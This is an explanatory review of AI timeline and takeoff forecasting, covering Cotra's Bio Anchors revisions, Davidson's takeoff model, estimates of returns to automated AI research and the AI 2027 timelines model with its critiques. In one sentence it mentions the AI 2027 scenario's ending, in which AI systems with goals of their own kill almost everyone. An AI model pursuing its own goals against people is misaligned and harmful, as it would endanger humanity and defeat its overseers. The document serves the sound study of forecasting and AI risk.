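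She had also assumed that a transformative AI must learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which would require training on long tasks. She hadn't seen much evidence that such training was becoming cheaper, but she decided that an AI could probably speed up AI research without it. This made the comparison with short tasks more plausible, and she gave explicit weight to a scaled-up language model, whose horizon is about one second. She also stopped treating spending and research progress as fixed trends, since profitable AI would attract more investment and might do some of the research itself. She credited Davidson and the researcher Carl Shulman for that point.

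New evidence ranked lower among her reasons. AI systems had kept improving as companies made them larger, but she had already assumed this in her model, so it only modestly raised her confidence. Scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much weight to give this. She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, raising it nearly tenfold. That correction equals about two and a half years of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

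Two findings partly offset the change in Cotra's forecast. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla implied that a brain-sized network would need more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower to sell useful language models than she expected.

Cotra's revision is well documented, with dated forecasts and a ranked list of reasons. Her list suggests that rethinking the model mattered more than new data, although she didn't say how many years each reason accounted for. Part of the ten-year change comes from accepting a less capable system as the trigger for transformation, which makes the two forecasts harder to compare. Her social circle may also have influenced her. She noted that most of it expected AI soon, and that for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. None of her listed reasons revised her estimate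 of the historical rate of algorithmic progress, which was the model's largest error.

By early 2026 she was working at METR, which tests AI systems, and was forecasting from measured performance instead of biological comparisons. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defined this to mean that a leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

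About a month later, she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) in Planned Obsolescence. She had expected that by December the best AI system would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By February, METR had already estimated 12 hours for a new system, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept her 10% estimate and called full automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. She also said she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out full automation in the near future. She gave no new median date for transformative AI.

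### Kokotajlo's move to 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast moved further and faster. The AI Futures Project's log of past forecasts lists his median as about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November, two months after Cotra posted her report. Neither entry is exactly a median date for human-level AI. His colleagues inferred the earlier one from his forecast of a 40% chance by 2040. The later one was his forecast of a 50% chance that AI would bring about a "point of no return" by 2030, which could come before transformative AI.

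In an online discussion about five years later, Kokotajlo said that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. Another participant objected that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo disagreed, writing that it was "playing around with the model that caused my intuitions to shift", though he added that the shift was hard to attribute exactly. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and that intuition still plays a central role in his own forecasts.

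His older comments support this account. He had written that everyone's timelines should come from variations on Cotra's model, and that he disagreed with her mainly about how much computation would be enough. But he was recalling the cause years later, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the same months of 2020. The report probably did cause much of the change, even though he rejected its forecast. He used Cotra's equations to work out what his own opinions about training requirements implied, and got a date twenty years earlier than hers.

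Eli Lifland's case is weaker evidence of the model's influence. His forecast moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, but he says in the AI Futures Project's log that he forgets exactly why. He thinks it was probably because progress was faster than expected, and "perhaps" also because he had taken in more of Cotra's 2022 update. Alexander barely changed his view, writing in Astral Codex Ten that the report was too close to what he already believed for the difference to matter.

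### Objections, and how they have aged

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on AI risk, attacked the whole method in a December 2021 essay. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available. AI systems use energy so differently from brains that the number is irrelevant, and he saw no reason to expect computation to be different. Moravec's forecast for 2010 had failed even though computers became as fast as Moravec predicted.

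Yudkowsky also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computation a task requires. Cotra's rate implied that 2006 methods could match any 2021 AI if given about fifty times the computation, which he found absurd. He expected researchers to find new approaches, and so expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

The value of better algorithms depends on whether the goal is to match old results or reach new ones, as Christiano's evidence from chess shows. With modern software, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about fifty times less computation than the winner, though modern hardware would have helped far more. But 1995 software can't reach modern strength on any realistic amount of hardware. Using AlexNet as a yardstick had the same weakness, because it measured only the computation saved in matching an old result.

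Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by brute-force training on long tasks, as the model assumes, and that the model leaves out obstacles such as a lack of training data. He valued the model for setting limits on reasonable opinion. He thought computation would be so plentiful by 2060 that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived. He put the chance at 50% by then and at least 10% by 2036. He replied to the criticism about power consumption that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had kept improving as it used more of them and no better measure existed.

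But he also set an upper limit. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, because every argument for it seemed to need several uncertain things to go right. Crox's update puts the date well before 2036. The model supported the lower limit better than the upper one, because the lower limit needed only cheap computation, while the upper one also required that nothing omitted from the model would speed things up.

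The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly repackages an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this criticism was mistaken, because it now looks as if AI will arrive before that trend ends. But nostalgebraist had added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also noticed that she had entered the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. Using ranges might have shown in 2020 which parameter the forecast was sensitive to.

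In 2026 Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the date. She had expected progress to come from larger training runs, and had roughly predicted the spending on them. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. Alexander put the error at about twenty years, and noted that the model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

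He judged the report partly against data and partly against other forecasts. The data show that effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed. Transformative AI had not arrived when he wrote, so he could not yet check whether her median date for it was twenty years too late.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made the more serious charge that Open Philanthropy and its allies had held badly mistaken views about AI, and that these views had determined its funding and crowded out better ones in public. His main example on timing was Cotra's thirty-year median. He recalled staff telling him in person that her report was representative of the organisation's thinking, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on such views. As evidence against the charge, he asked to see that people who expected AI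 sooner had controlled substantial funds, or that Open Philanthropy had promoted their views, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He said that tolerance of internal disagreement would not count.

One reply to the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that most of Open Philanthropy's safety funding went to work aimed at scenarios in which AI came early and the risk was high, because many staff had expected AI in less than thirty years and many also thought a grant could achieve more if AI came soon. If so, the median forecast date for AI was a poor guide to the grants, since a funder can reasonably prepare for an early arrival that it considers unlikely.

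A commenter who had worked on Davidson's model said a version with the same basic argument existed by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year on feedback and checks, and published two months after ChatGPT came out. This explains the delay without assuming any wish to hide an earlier date, but the public had only the slower forecast in the meantime. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took early dates seriously and demanded confidentiality because they feared others would hear that AI was important and not that it was dangerous. This account supports Yudkowsky's complaint about what the public heard but undermines his claim about what insiders believed.

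He had also accused effective altruists at Oxford, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Someone who had run a forecasting exercise at Oxford in 2017 replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum with eight researchers' median forecasts. They ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

Other defenders compared Cotra with forecasters outside the field. In 2020 she had projected a $1 billion training run by 2025. According to one commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a group of superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. The report gave readers who shared that outlook a reason to expect AI sooner. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" would have been better than giving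 wrong numbers.

Both sides rely mostly on memory, but Cotra had written about funding in 2022, before the dispute. She said that her ten-year revision should in theory shift money towards AI and away from other risks, such as pandemics. In practice it changed nothing, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk but lacked the staff to find and evaluate more grants. Her median date therefore probably didn't limit total spending on AI risk. It may still have influenced which applicants got the money, which was MIRI's concern.

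## Adding AI's own contribution to AI research: Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's original Bio Anchors model, algorithms and chips improve along fixed trends, and AI plays no part in the research. Davidson dropped this assumption in a report for Open Philanthropy in January 2023. In his model, AI systems do some of the research before they can do everything else, so later systems arrive sooner. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) set out his main results and said which of his views had changed.

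The model gives a date for human-level AI, but Davidson was mainly interested in the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it.

### How the feedback works

The calculation starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines what share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all of them would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training it to do 20% of them would take one ten-thousandth as much. The code calculates the requirements for other percentages from these two numbers.

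In Davidson's model, AI takes over a research task once it can do the task and there are enough chips to run it. People then move to the remaining tasks. If a laboratory's work consists of five equal tasks and AI takes over one, the staff can spend a quarter more time on each of the other four, so research goes about 1.25 times as fast. Davidson estimated that research would go about 1.3 times as fast when AI has automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, and 1.8 times as fast when it has automated 40%.

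These factors depend on people changing jobs quickly. Commenting on the report's weaknesses, Davidson wrote that delays in moving people to new jobs would slow takeoff but matter less in AI research than elsewhere. He didn't expect AI to replace everyone in a particular research job at once, though it might replace every truck driver.

The extra research raises effective compute by improving algorithms and chips. Davidson modeled this step using economists' models of innovation, in which progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Higher effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which speeds up research again. Investment adds to the effect, because the model assumes that investors recognize AI's value once it can do 6% of cognitive tasks and then increase spending faster.

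An example from the report shows how strong the feedback could become. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The example assumes that a doubling takes 100 times as many, or 4 million, by the time AI can do everything a researcher can. Training such an AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months takes chips that perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. If running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second, a tenth of those chips can run 100 million copies. Those copies would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson put the doubling time at about a month.

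With every parameter set to Davidson's best guess, AI in the model can do 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them in 2040. Crox later reran this version with newer data.

### The length of takeoff

Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily do 100%. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably give AI the task after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Actual use could lag far behind. Even if takeoff took three years, he expected AI to take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks in practice to doing more than 95%, provided its developers had made it pursue the goals they intended.

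His probabilities, on the condition that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, were as follows.

| Tasks counted | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research tasks only | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| All cognitive tasks, if training takes about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

These are his all-things-considered views. He ran the model many times with parameters drawn from ranges, then adjusted the output for sudden jumps in capability and practical delays, which the model leaves out. He called the results "very much in flux". He estimated a shorter takeoff for the whole economy than for AI research because he expected AI to automate research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development.

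The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate the first 20%, and on how fast effective compute grows. If the gap is ten-thousand-fold, takeoff lasts nearly six years when effective compute grows fivefold a year, three years when it grows about 22-fold, and two years when it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and could reach a hundredfold. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff to about two fifths of its length without that help.

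Davidson was unsure of the ten-thousand-fold gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a network three times larger takes about ten times as much computation to train. If no amount of training would let a chimpanzee do 20% of human cognitive tasks, the gap might be only tenfold. But AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so it might do the easiest fifth long before the rest. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without getting close to doing them all.

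### Davidson's and Alexander's changes of mind

Davidson gave several reasons for expecting AI sooner than he had a few years earlier. His model included two of them, that investment would rise once AI could do a few per cent of cognitive work and that AI would speed up AI research. He also expected companies to have so many chips by the mid-2030s that they could get much better results from existing systems, for example by running them many times and keeping the best answer. He thought this alone could easily bring the date forward by five years. Finally, newer data suggested that algorithms were improving faster than he had thought.

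He said that his probability of human-level AI by 2060 had risen, but didn't give the old or new figure. He also didn't say how long he had previously expected takeoff to last. We therefore know which way he revised his estimates and why, but not by how much.

He had previously given more weight to the worry that if AI can do 90% of tasks, the other 10% will limit its effect. He now thought that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up research and attract so much money that it would soon be able to do the rest.

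The report represents this worry with a parameter that economists call ρ, which describes how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If ρ is extremely negative, plenty of one input doesn't help at all, and automating 90% of research tasks speeds up research at most tenfold, as in the ten-hour job described earlier. Davidson used −0.5, which raises the maximum to a thousandfold in a simplified version with equally important tasks and unlimited AI labour. His new view doesn't depend on so large a speedup, because even a tenfold one would greatly shorten the wait for the last tasks. The view would fail if those tasks were vastly harder than the rest, or if progress on them depended on something other than research labour.

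After reading Davidson, Scott Alexander accepted that he had been wrong to call gradual takeoff "slow", and he wrote a long account of the model as penance. A takeoff in which AI improves without sudden jumps can still be over in three years. Gradual progress also brings full automation forward, because weaker systems start helping with research earlier. When Davidson held the difficulty of full automation fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. For example, a takeoff from 2036 to 2040 would become one from 2041 to 2043.

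Alexander didn't give a takeoff estimate from before he read the report. He suspected that forecasters adjust their parameters until a model gives the date people around them already expect, and that Davidson might have arrived at his date this way. He trusted the three-year takeoff more because it had no common expectation to match and sounded rather crazy.

### When software improvement feeds itself

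Davidson's model includes chips, which take years to design and manufacture. Software can change much faster, which raises the narrower question of whether software progress could keep accelerating if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

The answer depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which halves the time a given amount of work takes. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

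When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates, while below 1 the doublings get longer. In the last column below, the first doubling is assumed to take four and a half months, roughly the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.2 years |
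| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses estimates of *r* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI in 2025. The paper's co-authors include Davidson and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But two of the 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. At 0.38, each doubling takes three times as long as the last, and progress soon almost stops.

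Chan and colleagues averaged the figures for the three areas and calculated that AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 17 months of full automation. Their equation has separate numbers for how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once and for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages imply that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because Chan and colleagues also list duplicated effort among the obstacles. If doubling the workforce only doubled the speed and *r* stayed at their average of 1.39, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

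They give reasons why the true *r* could be lower or higher than estimated. The historical data come from years in which companies were also using far more computation, so some of the progress credited to research may have needed bigger training runs, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a system to use tools, and including these could make *r* higher. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research labour, which could bias the result either way. Economists have tested equations of this kind on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, and the equations may not apply to growth many times faster.

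"Efficiency" can refer to either running AI or training it. Running AI with less compute produces more researchers, whereas training it with less compute produces better ones. The estimates of *r* use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues had to assume that better researchers count as proportionally more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures the two effects separately. In its model, research consists of tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. Better technology gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stays the same, extra copies of an AI eventually add little.

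### Whether research needs more chips

The formula for doubling times also leaves out experiments. AI researchers usually have to test ideas for better training methods on chips, and experiments already use most of laboratories' research computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

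The parameter ρ also affects how much additional researchers speed up research when the number of chips is fixed. Suppose that researchers and chips matter equally at first, and that a laboratory gets a hundred times more researchers but no more chips. If ρ is 0.5, research speeds up about thirtyfold. If ρ is −0.5, it speeds up only 3.3-fold, and adding more researchers could never raise the speedup above fourfold.

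Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for computing power. They fitted two versions of an equation to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so extra AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. In the second version, which accounts for the growing size of the best models, they are complements, so a lack of chips would hold research back.

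The disagreement depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor. But the question is still open, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

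### Faults in the model

One critic, whose draft Davidson helped to improve, read the code of the 2023 model and found that it behaves strangely. If a user assumes that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for the easiest 20% unchanged, investors in the model wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years *earlier*.

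This happens because the code spaces all the requirements, including those below 20%, according to the gap between 20% and 100%. Widening the gap therefore raises the highest requirements and lowers the lowest.

| Share of tasks AI can do | FLOP needed, Davidson's best guess | FLOP needed, harder last tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
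| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Believing that the last tasks are harder is no reason to believe that AI can do 5% of tasks with a tenth of the computation. When the critic rewrote the code to remove this link, the change to the hardest tasks no longer affected the date when investors wake up, and takeoff in this scenario lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

The critic also disputed the claim that a slower takeoff reaches full automation sooner. The model gives this result if a user changes only the gap, but in reality, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also make it harder for AI to replace people in research. With a gap of 10^7, a ρ of −1.25 and one further change to the model, takeoff is slower and full automation comes later. This weakens Alexander's conclusion that a gradual takeoff ends sooner, but not his conclusion that a takeoff without jumps can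 still be fast, which depends only on how quickly effective compute crosses the gap.

Trent Kannegieter (2023), in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gave five arguments for later dates. Davidson encouraged him to post them and replied that the review made many good points, but he disagreed with parts of it. Kannegieter tested the effect of changing the parameter for how well research divides among many workers. Ten times as many researchers make research five times as fast at Davidson's value of 0.7, but only about a quarter faster at 0.1. With everything else at Davidson's best guess, the lower value delays full automation by five years. That delay is short given that the change removes most of the benefit of extra researchers, which suggests that rising spending accounts for much of the date in this version. The corresponding number in Ho and Whitfill's later averages is 1.4,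 higher than either value, though the averages are too uncertain to settle the matter.

Kannegieter also worried about the quality of training data. He accepted that AI-generated data would help, but only if each item was true to the real world and the dataset as a whole had the right mix. This objection now applies more to some fields than others. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on systems that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research has many tasks that systems can learn in this way. In biology, a system may have to wait for slow and expensive results from the real world.

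Both sets of criticisms leave the basic feedback loop in place. The model's largest visible error so far is that Davidson expected investors to start spending heavily on AI around 2034, which made its dates too late. Chan and colleagues note that by 2026 the leading AI companies were investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Davidson had acknowledged that not modelling firms' incentives to invest was a significant weakness.

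### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before most other work, and this seems to be happening, judging by the laboratories' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

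If that 26% is comparable with Davidson's measure, takeoff in AI research, as he defined it, began in mid-2026, and he gave it a 30% chance of finishing within three years. The comparison is loose because he counted tasks that AI could do profitably, while Anthropic counted work inside one company. The remaining tasks may also be harder. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

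Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would need to increase research effort for progress to sustain itself, because a large share of automated work doesn't show that this is happening. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on many benchmark tests. A 10% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises a system's score by about 0.6 points. They assumed that *r* is 1, so research effort must rise by 10% to produce another 10% improvement in efficiency. Each one-point gain on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

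Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

For a rough estimate of the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside a model that scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required nearly a twelvefold gain.

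Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because faster engineers speed up only part of the research. In a separate survey by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would work out to only 4% per point. But both percentages are averages over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point's effect is growing. Chan and colleagues, who cite their calculation, expect that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

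The threshold is also uncertain. It depends strongly on the rate of algorithmic progress, the same number that led to Bio Anchors' error. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. They cite a newer estimate of tenfold annual progress, which counts gains from every stage of training. Using that estimate, while still assuming that research effort triples, raises *r* to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the 4% estimate would still be below it.

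Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. How much this matters depends on how laboratories divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of it goes to running AI.

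Even if the feedback crosses the threshold, it may not stay there. Suppose training an AI consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost can't fall by more than half, however good AI gets at that one, and the acceleration stops until AI can also improve the other. Progress might also accelerate only in areas like coding and mathematics, where a system can check its own work quickly. Davidson's three-year estimate describes an acceleration across the whole range of economically valuable tasks, but Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow one is more likely in the near term.

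## The AI 2027 timelines model and its replacement

The feedback between AI and AI research is also central to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose members have kept the fullest record of how a model changed their minds. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading American company automates its coding in early 2027 and about a year later has AI far better than people at every cognitive task. In the ending the group thought more likely, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. Alongside the scenario, the group published a model of when AI would automate coding. It replaced that model in December 2025 and has updated the replacement twice since.

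The year in the title predates the timelines model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said that 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing in early 2024. The team worked on the model late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mainly used it to explain their reasoning. Any influence the model had on them should therefore show up in their later forecasts rather than in the story.

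### Extending the trend in task length

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would first have a superhuman coder. This means that, with 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of an AI for every research engineer it has, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method starts from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. The best public system in early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it completed 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

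They then had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects could automate real coding work. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so he set the requirement on METR's scale at ten working years. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. At 4.5 months per doubling, going from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes just over 16 doublings, or 73 months. Reaching Jurkovic's requirement takes ten doublings, or 45 months.

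The doublings might also get shorter. Someone who can finish a one-month project seems to need few new skills for a two-month one, and the same may be true of AI. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings would then take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, so Lifland's 16 would take about 37 months instead of 73.

Finally, progress speeds up as AI starts to help with research. In a typical run with Lifland's numbers, algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast in 2025 as they would without AI, and 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. This speedup applies to only half of AI progress in the model, because the other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't affect.

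The last column below gives the dates the AI Futures Project later reported for Lifland's median parameters. The middle column gives the results of the same calculation assuming no help from AI. Both include a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough.

| Doublings | Superhuman coder without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| All the same length | mid-2031 | September 2028 |
| Each 10% shorter | mid-2028 | January 2027 |

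So AI's help cuts the wait almost in half, and shrinking doublings cut it almost in half again.

A second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between the test and real work. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch also used this method and endorsed it in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but their median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. They allowed 11 months for AI to learn to handle large codebases and 18 months for it to learn to work without automatic feedback, while Lifland allowed 3 and 6. Most of these estimates are guesses, so forecasters who agree on the method can differ by five years.

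Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either method gave him, because he thought the model might be flawed or missing something.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the forecast. One of its main objections was to the version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so time horizons become infinite by the end of 2028. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. One reader ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median moved only to 2035.

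titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data therefore could not justify the choice of curve, and titotal thought the arguments for it were weak as well.

When run backwards, the model also implied that AI progress was at least 60% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. The report fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges.

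Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they would correct several mistakes, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of the model. But they defended including factors with little supporting data, because they considered them too important to leave out. They also wrote that the criticisms would not move their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

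In July his median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033. In its forecast log, the AI Futures Project attributes the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. The log has no estimate of how much each contributed.

### A gain that happens only once

The largest correction came before titotal's critique. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after Peter Johnson sent him comments, and he credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. Together, the changes moved his median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other.

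In the simpler method, 13 of the 18 months came from accounting for diminishing returns to software research, which the team hadn't realised the April model ignored. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever.

That would be right if each improvement were as easy to find as the last. The revised model assumes instead that every doubling of cumulative research effort gives the same amount of progress. If *Q* is cumulative effort, *S* is software efficiency and *r* is the returns to research from Davidson's work, then

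S = Q^r

Software efficiency, *S*, grows at *r* times the growth rate of *Q*. The growth rate of *Q* is *R*/*Q*, where *R* is the research done per year. While *R* grows at a steady rate *n*, *R*/*Q* settles at *n*, so *S* grows at *r* × *n*.

Suppose that AI doubles *R* from today onwards. *R*/*Q* and the growth rate of *S* both double at once. But the extra research also adds to *Q*, which gradually approaches twice what it would have been. As it does, *R*/*Q* falls back to *n*, and software efficiency returns to its old growth rate, at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached.

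In the table, *r* is 1, research effort triples every year before AI's help is counted, and software efficiency starts at 1.

| Years | No help | Permanent doubling, April model | Permanent doubling, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 17 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 53 |
| 4 | 81 | 6,561 | 161 |

With diminishing returns, doubling the speed of research never quite doubles software efficiency compared with what it would have been without the speedup. At this pace, efficiency doubles in less than eight months, so the speedup brings any level of efficiency forward by less than eight months, whereas in the April model it halves the wait, however long that is.

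AI can still keep progress accelerating, but only if its help keeps growing, because each further doubling of research effort brings a gain of the same size.

### Where the five years went

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, still extends METR's trend, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. If AI doesn't automate much work soon, companies won't be able to keep increasing their computing power and staff at recent rates, and the trend should slow. The model also includes the computing power needed for experiments, which the old one left out.

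The AI Futures Project ran both models with Lifland's median parameters, using the version of the old model in which doubling times shrink. The predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the trend in time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
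| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | about 1 year |

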